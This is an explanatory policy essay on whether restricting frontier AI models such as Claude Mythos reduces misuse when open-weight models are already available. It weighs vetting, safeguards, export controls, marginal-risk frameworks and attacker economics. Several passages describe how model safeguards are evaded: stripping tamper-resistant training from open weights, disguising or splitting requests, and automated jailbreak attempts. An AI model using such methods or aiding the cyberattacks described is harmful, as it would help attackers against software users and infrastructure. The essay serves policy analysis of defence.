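# Does restricting frontier AI models reduce misuse when older, cheaper models already suffice?

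## What is restricted and what is already available

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. The companies that build these models, and lately governments, limit who may use them, mainly to stop people from breaking into computer systems or making weapons with them. Restriction is any measure that keeps some users from a model or from some of its abilities, such as a limited release, an identity check, an account ban or a refusal. Older and smaller models, known as commodity models, stay cheap and easy to obtain. Some are sold as a service. Others are open-weight, which means that anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Whether restriction reduces misuse depends largely on how much an attacker can do with commodity models.

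On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from the public for computer security reasons. The model could find vulnerabilities (flaws in software) and write exploits (working attacks that use those flaws) with little or no human help. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch post for the programme, reports thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received the model for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, adds that the partners may use it only for cybersecurity work, and that the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities did not require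 it to withhold the model.

Anthropic was more worried about models writing exploits than finding flaws, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026). The clearest test comes from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. The researchers had each model try to turn those flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take control of a machine remotely, and they had a complete exploit the next morning. A thousand runs against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and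 produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. All of these comparisons are with Anthropic's own earlier models, so they don't show how close a downloadable model could come.

None of this affected the open models already in circulation, whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models. Among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times the size of others, so when people say that attackers already have open models, it matters a good deal which ones they mean.

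### Forms of restriction and whom they stop

Withholding a model altogether keeps everyone outside the company that trained it from using it, unless they steal the weights. That includes software maintainers who would have used it for defence. Anthropic, which wanted defenders to have Mythos first, never withheld it altogether.

Vetted access opens the model to applicants who show who they are and what they do. Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its product page for the current version. Since October 2026, security teams have applied through a Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access. Accepted teams work with reduced safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Vetting stops people who cannot pass for a legitimate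 security team, probably including most petty criminals. It is less effective against a spy inside an accepted organisation or an intruder who steals its login, and each new member gives such people another way in.

Safeguards are measures by which a deployed model refuses, detects or blocks harmful requests, so a company can sell a dangerous model to the public with some of its abilities closed off. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), when a request falls into certain categories of hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation (training one model on another's outputs), Fable 5 passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. Shortly before the release, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing*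 that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release, because hacking skills are useful for both attack and defence. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, so they catch some harmless requests, and says they trigger in under 5% of sessions. Safeguards stop users who ask plainly but are weaker against someone who patiently disguises a request or breaks it into innocent-looking pieces.

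A developer can ban an account only after noticing the misuse, so bans depend on records. Anthropic by default requires Mythos users to accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring. A ban stops an attacker unless they can open a second account, in which case it only interrupts them.

All of these measures depend on the developer also withholding the weights. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, explains that a developer can filter inputs and outputs and decide who connects while the model runs only on machines it controls. Once the weights are public, a user needs only minutes and a few dozen examples to undo even training designed to resist tampering. Taking down the download page slows the spread but doesn't remove existing copies. The Institute reports from joint work with the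 research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford that filtering dangerous material out of the training data made models more than ten times as resistant to later tampering as defences added after training. Filtering should work best where the danger lies in particular facts. It looks less promising for hacking. Carlini and colleagues report that nobody trained Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits and that the skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning, which developers are unlikely to filter out.

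Withholding weights also restricts only the company that does it. Özcan and colleagues point out that one developer can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly.

### What government review covers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence, and it does not distinguish between open and closed models.

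That line came in August, with the voluntary framework that implements the order. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which drew on several people briefed on White House meetings of 4 August, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the same exemption the next morning. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, also reported it in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), but added that open-weight models could still face review if their abilities increase sharply. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) says only that open models appear to be excluded.

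The exclusion therefore seems well supported, though the evidence for it consists of anonymous accounts, possibly from overlapping sources, of a document the White House chose not to publish. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage among the things outsiders did not know. Even people who attended the briefings left without a clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk.

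The exclusion changes little for Chinese models, since a voluntary scheme cannot compel their makers to comply. The consultant Joseph Hoefer told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." Those are advanced open models from Moonshot and Alibaba.

The government has also used compulsion, again against closed models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable and Mythos, which took both away from the public. Anthropic has since restored access. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received clearance for a broad launch in July. The Center, a think tank critical of the administration, regards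 the arrangement as licensing under another name. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* similarly objects that developers can lose a flagship product with little warning and under criteria the public has never seen. Such an order works because the owner of a closed model can shut off access to it, which nobody can do for a model already stored on thousands of private hard drives.

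MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks that governments give up too easily on restricting open models. His opponents say that reviewing an open model is pointless because anyone can strip its safeguards, and that banning one only takes it away from law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, and that most users get open weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which an American ban could cover. He concedes that a ban could not easily reach offshore hosts, and looks to an agreement with China to cover them. His argument is stronger for models not yet released than for those already out. A ban would make a dangerous model less convenient to use, but an attacker needs only one copy, and a determined group with its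 own hardware would lose little.

### The harm that restriction can prevent

An attacker who loses a frontier model turns to a substitute, meaning the best tool still within reach. What counts is therefore marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what attackers could do with the tools they already have. The harm that a restriction prevents follows from it:

> Harm prevented = the sum, over groups of attackers, of (number of attackers) × (share truly denied access) × (success rate with the frontier model − success rate with the best substitute) × (harm per success)

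Each success rate is the chance that an attacker in the group carries out a successful attack within a fixed period, such as a year. "Truly denied" excludes anyone who gets around the restriction. The substitute doesn't have to be an open-weight model. When Fable 5 turns a user away, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 in the same window, so Anthropic itself sets a minimum for how capable the substitute is.

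Suppose 1,000 unskilled groups and 10 skilled groups want to carry out attacks, and a restriction actually prevents half of each kind from using the frontier model.

| Group | Attackers | Truly denied | Success with frontier model | Success with substitute | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 1,000 | 50% | 6% | 5% | 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5 |
| Skilled | 10 | 50% | 60% | 20% | 10 × 0.5 × 0.40 = 2 |

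Restriction stops five small attacks and two large ones. If a large attack does 100 times the harm of a small one, the restriction prevents 205 units of harm, 200 of them from the large attacks. Stopping the skilled groups still accounts for more than half of the benefit as long as a large attack does over two and a half times the harm of a small one. This would be hard to see in a count of incidents, because successful attacks fall by only about a tenth, from 66 to 59, while harm falls by almost a third, from 660 units to 455.

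The formula leaves out the harm to honest users who lose access to the model. It also leaves out much of what Anthropic hoped to gain from Glasswing, which was to let defenders repair important software before similar models became common. Repairs lower the attacker's success rate with every model, including the substitute. The formula also describes only one point in time. The substitute improves from month to month, so a restriction that prevents a lot of harm in April may prevent very little by the following spring.

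Disagreement about restriction is mostly disagreement about three of these quantities, any of which can bring the result to zero.

The substitute may suffice. If the skilled groups also succeeded 60% of the time with a downloadable model, perfect enforcement would stop none of their attacks. How well the substitute works depends on the task. Carlini and colleagues ran several models against about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-step scale. On the two lowest steps, the older Opus 4.6 caused some 250 to 275 crashes, almost half as many as Mythos Preview's 595. On the top step, complete control of the program, Mythos Preview succeeded ten times and Opus 4.6 never did. Limiting attackers to an older model therefore hinders those who want to take over software much more than those who only want to crash it. MacCarthy's proposed ban on dangerous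 open models would prevent harm by making the substitute worse.

The attacker may also be unable to use either model. The two success rates are then equal because both are close to zero, and the attacks fail with or without a restriction. The unskilled groups in the example are nearly in this position, because an exploit is only part of an attack. Someone still has to choose a target, stay hidden and turn access into money or damage. The Anthropic staff who woke up to a finished exploit had no security training, but they were engineers at an AI company and did not have to do the rest of an attack. A later frontier model might do the rest for unskilled groups, so their success rate may not stay close to zero.

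Finally, a rule that excludes half of the attackers on paper may stop almost none of them in practice if they come back through new accounts, stolen logins or disguised requests. The groups with the most to gain from a frontier model also tend to have the skill and money to get around a restriction, so the example probably overstates how many of them are denied access when it assumes half of each group is. If the restriction denied access to only one in ten of the skilled groups, the harm prevented would fall from 205 units to 45.

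## The case that restriction changes little

Sceptics expect restriction to prevent little harm, either because attackers already have good enough tools or because most of them would not bother with better ones. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, takes the first view. He writes that open-weight models are already powerful enough for many attacks and that people with illegal plans will have little trouble getting them, so policymakers should work on limiting the damage from misuse. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, finds the same view behind a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He interprets the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep AI's hacking abilities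 in benign hands.

Someone can believe that restriction changes little without believing that AI is harmless. Rescorla, for example, believes that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders and may do so for some time.

### The marginal-risk framework

The sceptics' main analytical tool is a framework from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). It assesses the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Its six steps draw on threat modelling, the computer-security practice of describing attackers and their means before choosing defences. Phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent emails to obtain passwords or money, shows how the framework works.

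| Step | What an analyst has to establish | AI-written phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how | Low-skilled criminals plan a campaign and leave the writing to a language model |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm occurs without open models | Phishing is already common, so the analyst needs to know how often it succeeds and what it costs |
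| Existing defences | What stops such attacks now, and how well | Spam filters, browser warnings and operating-system protections work against human and AI writers alike |
| Evidence of added risk | Whether open models get attackers further, given those defences | AI-written emails would have to slip past the filters more often or fool more people |
| Ease of defence | How readily defenders can adapt | Email providers can improve their filters, partly by using AI |
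| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion takes for granted | For example, that writing the emails was what held criminals back |

Kapoor and colleagues then graded a 2023 study by Julian Hazell, who had argued that language models make large-scale personalised phishing easier. Hazell identified the threat clearly and partly covered the existing risk and the ease of defence. His study fell short on the other three steps, and in particular he did not examine whether the emails would get past the existing protections in email services and operating systems. A criminal who can write ten times as many emails gains little if filters catch nearly all of them.

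A second reason that restricting a model does little against phishing is that a model asked to write an email can't tell phishing from marketing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who both worked on the framework, make this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A phishing attack consists of harmless-looking tasks, such as reading social media profiles and writing a persuasive email, and only the attacker's own software combines them into a crime. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest businesses. The argument is convincing for a single email, but a company that hosts its model can also see the account behind the request and thousands of similar requests from it.

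Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six had left out part of the analysis. The exception was a study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. Its failure to show that open models add risk does not mean that they add none.

They also assessed two cases themselves and found considerable added risk in only one, the use of open image models to make fake sexual images of real people. Users could adapt these models to depict a particular person and then run them on a laptop or phone. Even so, they thought it generally infeasible to stop the spread of the underlying models, and preferred to target the specially adapted versions and the sites that distribute the images. Restriction may therefore not work even when a model's marginal risk is high.

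The framework paper rated the added risk from open models as low for finding software vulnerabilities. Attackers had long had free tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of unexpected inputs until something breaks. In the paper's test, ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open one, both spotted the flaw in a piece of code. This is the framework's best-known finding in favour of openness, but it is now a poor guide to frontier models, since spotting a flaw in a few lines of code is far easier than what Mythos Preview did to Firefox. The finding also depended on two stated assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Restriction can help keep the first assumption true, which is partly why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

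### Why controls would have to grow

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in response to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, in which Thompson (2026) says that AI's unpredictable new abilities may justify extraordinary government action. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet occurred, burdens people who did not cause them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. By that standard, the export controls that ended public access to Fable and Mythos in June 2026 were close to the extreme. A voluntary test before release is much milder, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it could give defenders useful time.

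Narayanan and Kapoor's central comparison is with nuclear weapons. Keeping those weapons from spreading has taken a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. This was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no such physical bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adversaries, especially states, to match frontier models within months.

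A government that still wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to tighten its controls year after year. Licensing the few companies that can afford to train a frontier model is fairly simple. As training becomes cheaper, more organisations can build an equally capable model, and the government has to watch more data centres, ban open-weight releases and perhaps approve each new model. It might even limit where researchers can travel. Governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years. Narayanan and Kapoor want advocates of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, also starts from falling costs but sees the delay as time to prepare.

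The comparison is mostly fair, though it understates how much AI depends on hardware. Training a frontier model still takes many specialised chips, which is why the United States controls their export. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those controls a modest measure but doubt that they keep dangerous abilities from foreign attackers, who can download a trained model without owning the chips needed to train one.

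Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. When worms began to spread across the early internet and some teenagers knocked major websites offline, software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and got better at distributing repairs, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar help for places that are still poorly defended, such as schools, hospitals and power grids. A repaired hospital network is safer against every attacker, whichever model they use, but a policy that depends on scarcity can fail all at once if someone steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* makes a similar argument, comparing AI to malware, which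 is hard to contain and easy to adapt.

Efforts to build resilience have also fallen short. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that Mythos and other new models have sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities but not their repair. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders know about but have not fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the federal government has done little for resilience, which needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the president can restrict a company almost single-handedly. They also concede that restriction may help in the short run and that attackers may have the advantage for a while. Their argument is therefore much stronger against permanent government control than against a company holding back a model for a few months while others repair their software.

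### Attackers who keep their old tools

The other sceptical argument is that criminals have little reason to learn new methods while old ones are still profitable, so a better tool may go unused even when nobody restricts it. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) models this idea mathematically and tests it on records of real attacks. It covers mass attackers, who target very large numbers of computers and don't much mind which ones.

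Such an attacker already has a working exploit. It earns less each month as people update their software, but keeping it going costs almost nothing. A new exploit requires a large payment up front. The attacker does best to wait until income from the old one has fallen far enough, and the model gives the length of the wait as

> T* = (1/δ) × ln[ C/r − (δ/(δ + λ)) × M ]

Here C is the cost of developing the new exploit, r is the income from each compromised machine, and M is the number of additional machines the new exploit would open up. λ is the rate at which owners repair their machines, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The wait is longer when the exploit is expensive and shorter when it would open up many more machines.

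Suppose that each machine brings in $10, a new exploit opens up 4,000 more machines, and both rates are 1% a day. The attacker waits about 690 days if the exploit costs $30,000 and about 620 days if it costs $25,000, but has no reason to wait if it costs $20,000. A lower cost therefore changes this attacker's behaviour very little until it reaches a threshold, where the wait disappears.

Allodi and colleagues ran their test on data that the security company Symantec had collected from more than a million computers, covering up to three years of attacks on each. They extracted the data in July 2013 and built about 2.3 million observations, each summarising a pair of successive attacks on similar machines. For roughly the first 800 days after an attack, the next attack was more likely to use the same vulnerability than a new one. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same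 exploit. Attackers tended to use only one exploit for each version of a program and preferred vulnerabilities that were easy to exploit.

If criminals behave the same way with AI, many of those who lose access to a frontier model would not have used it anyway. But this inference calls for caution because the data are more than a decade old, and the best-fitting simple regression explained only about 13% of the variation in how many machines were hit. Allodi and colleagues also mention a rival explanation, that only a few people had the skill to write exploits. If so, a better model could relieve that shortage of skill. The study also leaves out the highly skilled groups that pick a few valuable targets, and a frontier model is likely to make the most difference for those groups.

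In one exception to the general pattern in the data, attackers used two different exploits against Internet Explorer 7. The code for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the other, so the second exploit took almost no work to make. This fits the model's prediction that attackers no longer have to choose which flaws to use as the work needed for a new exploit approaches zero. The exception matters for AI because Anthropic's cheap search of OpenBSD suggests that at least the first step, finding flaws, is quickly getting cheaper. Work aversion is thus a reason to expect little from restriction only while new exploits take a lot of work, and frontier models are among the things most likely to reduce that work. Studies of criminal forums can show more directly whether attackers have begun to change their habits.

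### Late evidence and rare disasters

A framework that requires evidence of added risk can leave governments waiting until the harm has happened. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that demands for more evidence helped delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a dilemma in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed.

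Sceptics reply that restrictions also harm people. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when confident evidence shows an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict, which is reasonable only if someone is collecting the evidence. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare new models with the tools already available, more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues asked for that comparison. Without it, a rule that requires it will favour release whatever the true risk is. Both sides want more evidence. Casper and colleagues want governments to make the search for it their first regulatory aim, and Narayanan and Kapoor also call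 for research into how attackers actually use AI.

A different objection is that the baseline keeps moving. If ten successive models each raise yearly harm by a tenth, no single release looks alarming, but harm ends up at about 2.6 times its original level. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore says companies or regulators should set a tolerable level of risk before they measure marginal risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. OpenAI made the second kind of comparison for its open-weight gpt-oss models, measuring them against existing models that included the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).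 Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI chose this shifting baseline itself, without outside oversight.

The right baseline depends on the decision. To judge whether restricting one model would stop attacks this year, an analyst has to count the tools attackers have this year, as the sceptics do. That comparison can't show whether the total risk is acceptable, or whether all developers should have stopped earlier. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that companies that judge themselves against each other may all lower their safeguards, each believing it has added no risk.

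Rare disasters are the hardest case for the sceptics. If a restriction lowered the yearly chance of an attack causing a trillion dollars in damage by one in ten thousand, it would prevent an average of $100 million in damage a year. Yet in almost every year, nobody could point to anything it had prevented. Studies of ordinary crime would correctly find that the restriction had no effect on such crime, but they would not measure this benefit.

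Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the one-in-ten-thousand figure. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of earlier ones, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restriction could make a disaster more likely, because if everyone depends on a few approved models, a flaw in one could affect everyone. They prefer measures that would help even if their view of AI is wrong, and most work on resilience does this.

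This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but it is an equally good reason to distrust certainty that the risk is negligible. It also doesn't require choosing between resilience and restriction. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to control access may divert money and political attention from repairing infrastructure. That could happen, but Project Glasswing combined the two.

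Even if most attackers can manage without a frontier model, restriction changes little only if the few who could do the most damage also gain little from one or can get it anyway. Substitutes must be good enough for the most harmful attacks as well as for phishing. The security company AISLE claims that the surrounding system matters more than the model, which would support the sceptics here if it holds for complete attacks. Defenders must also be either unable to use the months that restriction gives them or able to make the same repairs without that extra time.

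## Two cases for restriction: denying access and buying time

People who want to restrict frontier models give two reasons. Some want to deny access because they think certain abilities are so dangerous that terrorists and similar groups should never have them. Others expect the abilities to spread whatever anyone does, and hope that delaying the spread will give defenders more time to prepare. People often confuse the two reasons because either could justify holding back a model like Mythos Preview. But they lead to different policies once a comparable open-weight model appears. Anyone who wants to deny access must then try to suppress the open model as well, while someone who only wanted to buy time can let the restriction end if defenders have used the time to prepare.

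### Keeping dangerous abilities from a few people

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a detailed case for denying access. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They distinguish rival great powers from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. A great power has a lot to lose, so the threat of sabotage or retaliation can restrain it. Terrorists are less predictable, and AI may make attacks harder to trace, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit what such groups can do.

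They think the threat from even a handful of people can justify these measures, because a single success could do so much harm. A pathogen copies itself, so a small release can grow into an epidemic. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group with guidance from AI could be far deadlier. They make the same argument about power grids and water systems, which only states and very skilled teams can seriously damage now.

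Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread if it helps defenders more than attackers, and limit it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. If it favours attackers but does only local harm, they consider restriction debatable. They place attacks on critical infrastructure in the catastrophic group because of patch lag, the time between the release of a repair and its installation. A water plant may be unable to stop running while someone updates its software, or the company that wrote the software may have closed years ago. They concede that frequently updated programs such as the Chrome browser suffer much less from this delay, so their argument covers only part of computer security.

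Their proposals have three parts. The first is compute security: knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping smugglers from moving them. Sellers would need licences that record each chip and its buyer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check. A chip could also estimate its position from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if it was in the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to enriched uranium and cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests.

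Information security, the second pillar, protects model weights and research from theft. They deliberately settle for less than perfect security. A company should be able to stop a well-funded terrorist organisation, or an employee who wants to publish the weights on principle, but keeping out a superpower's spies could take years and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American AI companies depend. They worry less about theft by a rival state than about publication, which makes a model available to everyone. They would like an international agreement not to release the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

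The third pillar, AI security, consists mainly of safeguards on models that the public can use. Trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and identity checks would each catch some of what the others miss. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, some protected models withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got through. Needing that many attempts is a serious obstacle for a person typing requests by hand but a much smaller one for a program that generates them automatically, unless the company notices the attempts and closes the account.

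The pillars do much less about open models, which a terrorist group can download. Once open-weight models approach a dangerous ability, protection therefore depends mostly on the proposed international agreement, which no government can create alone.

### Attacks that need fewer people

The case for denial would be stronger if AI could carry out an entire attack. A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent would plan and run an operation against a well-defended network for weeks or months without human direction. At present, skilled people have to maintain access, avoid detection, decide when to act and tailor their tools to each target. A single software update can undo that tailoring. A shortage of these people limits how many operations even a large intelligence service can run.

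In the XZ Utils case, which came to light in 2024, someone spent years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained a small program used in many Linux systems, then hid a back door in it. An AI agent with the same skills could attempt hundreds of these deceptions at once, which could let a medium-sized criminal group do work that once required a leading intelligence agency.

Autonomous agents would save attackers labour, but other obstacles would remain. Many industrial plants have mechanical safety devices, such as pressure-relief valves, that software cannot override. Planning physical damage may also require testing on real equipment, which an agent would find hard to buy and set up. Agents would therefore be more likely to increase the number of skilled attacks than the damage done by the worst ones.

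The first such agents would probably be expensive to develop, perhaps tens of millions of dollars each, and would need specialists to adapt them. The United States and China would be the most likely to have them early, because both have frontier models and large cyber forces. Other states and well-organised criminals could follow once open-weight models became good enough and someone leaked a working scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and splits up its task. A scaffold is much harder to guard than a model because it may fit in an ordinary file. Frontier weights can fill terabytes, so a company can slow their theft by capping how much data leaves its data centre. Eventually a skilled individual might run an agent for a few thousand dollars. Nobody knows how long that would take, and the computing bill for months of continuous work could delay this even if the model were free.

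The prospect of such a spread is a reason to start denying access early, though it also raises doubt that the policy can last.

### Why a fixed ability becomes cheaper

Toner's 2025 article *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to Hendrycks and colleagues. She accepts most of their premises: AI could make very destructive attacks much easier, some people will attempt them, society is not ready, and a single attack could kill thousands or even millions. But she rejects the conclusion that only strict control over access can deal with the danger.

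Her main distinction is between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the most capable models at any given time. Because the best model keeps getting more expensive to train, a government that targets the frontier only has to watch a few companies. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice break into a power grid. That ability may require a world-class computing cluster when it first appears, but only a good gaming laptop a couple of years later. Terrorist misuse falls under fixed-capability targets, because a group needs only a model that is good enough for its attack.

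Toner modifies the comparison with nuclear weapons by supposing that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinks every year. Inspectors would then end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

The economics behind this come from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They break the cost of training into two steps. Money buys computation, at a rate that depends on the hardware, and computation produces performance, at a rate that depends on the algorithms:

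> performance = f_a( f_h( investment ) )

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time. In the studies Pilz and colleagues cite, the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and every nine months better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition. Together these trends would halve the cost of a given level of performance about every six and a half months, reducing $1,000 to about $6 over four years. The actual cost of training one image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

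Suppose that a dangerous ability first costs $100 million to train and that its cost falls at the same rate.

| Years after the ability first appears | Cost of training a model with that ability | What the same performance as a new $100 million model would have cost at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $8 million | $1.3 billion |
| 4 | $600,000 | $16 billion |

Pilz and colleagues call the fall in cost the access effect, because it lets more actors reach a given ability. The same progress also produces a performance effect, in which anyone who keeps spending $100 million gets a much better model than before. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones, even while their older abilities spread. Both terms come from Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe's *Social and Governance Implications of Improved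 Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of data that training requires.

The performance effect may help defenders. By the time a small group can match last year's frontier model, a leading company has a better one it can use to search for flaws. Pilz and colleagues see several limits to this advantage. Some fields favour the attacker so strongly that a better model doesn't help enough. A very capable protein model, for instance, might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. States can also train models much closer to the frontier than individuals can. And the lead shrinks where performance has a ceiling. If a follower's model can already find nearly every flaw in a program, the leader's model can find few others, and security depends on how quickly someone repairs the flaws.

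These calculations describe actors who train their own models. When a company publishes its weights, everyone else can use the model without paying to train it, and the access effect that might have taken years happens in a day. Falling costs limit how long a restriction can last, and one open release can end it much earlier. For this reason, Pilz and colleagues recommend that developers give weights only to responsible researchers.

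### The adaptation buffer

Toner would use the period before an ability spreads, which she calls the adaptation buffer, to prepare for it. The buffer begins when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and it ends when models with that ability are widely available. Others have described much the same thing. Pilz and colleagues write of a "critical period". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed ones. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, uses the phrase "defender's window". OpenAI has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells models to those defenders, but that doesn't make the idea wrong.

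Limited restrictions can lengthen the buffer by delaying its end. Toner supports the usual practice of keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents arrive months or years later. Better forecasts and tests can also lengthen the buffer by making it start earlier. Companies had already tested how much their models help people make biological weapons, and Toner concluded in 2025 that the buffer for known pathogens had begun. Earlier warning is the more attractive method because it takes nothing away from honest users. It also helps defenders who never receive the restricted model. The Five Eyes warning that Uren discussed also called for action, which a strategy of delay needs.

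Toner's proposed preparations go well beyond using good models against bad ones. Governments could teach infrastructure operators what to expect and help them change how they work. Software companies could build frontier models' abilities into ordinary security products before attackers have similar models. Someone also has to plan how the economy would recover from a large attack. Toner presents these ideas as sketches and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

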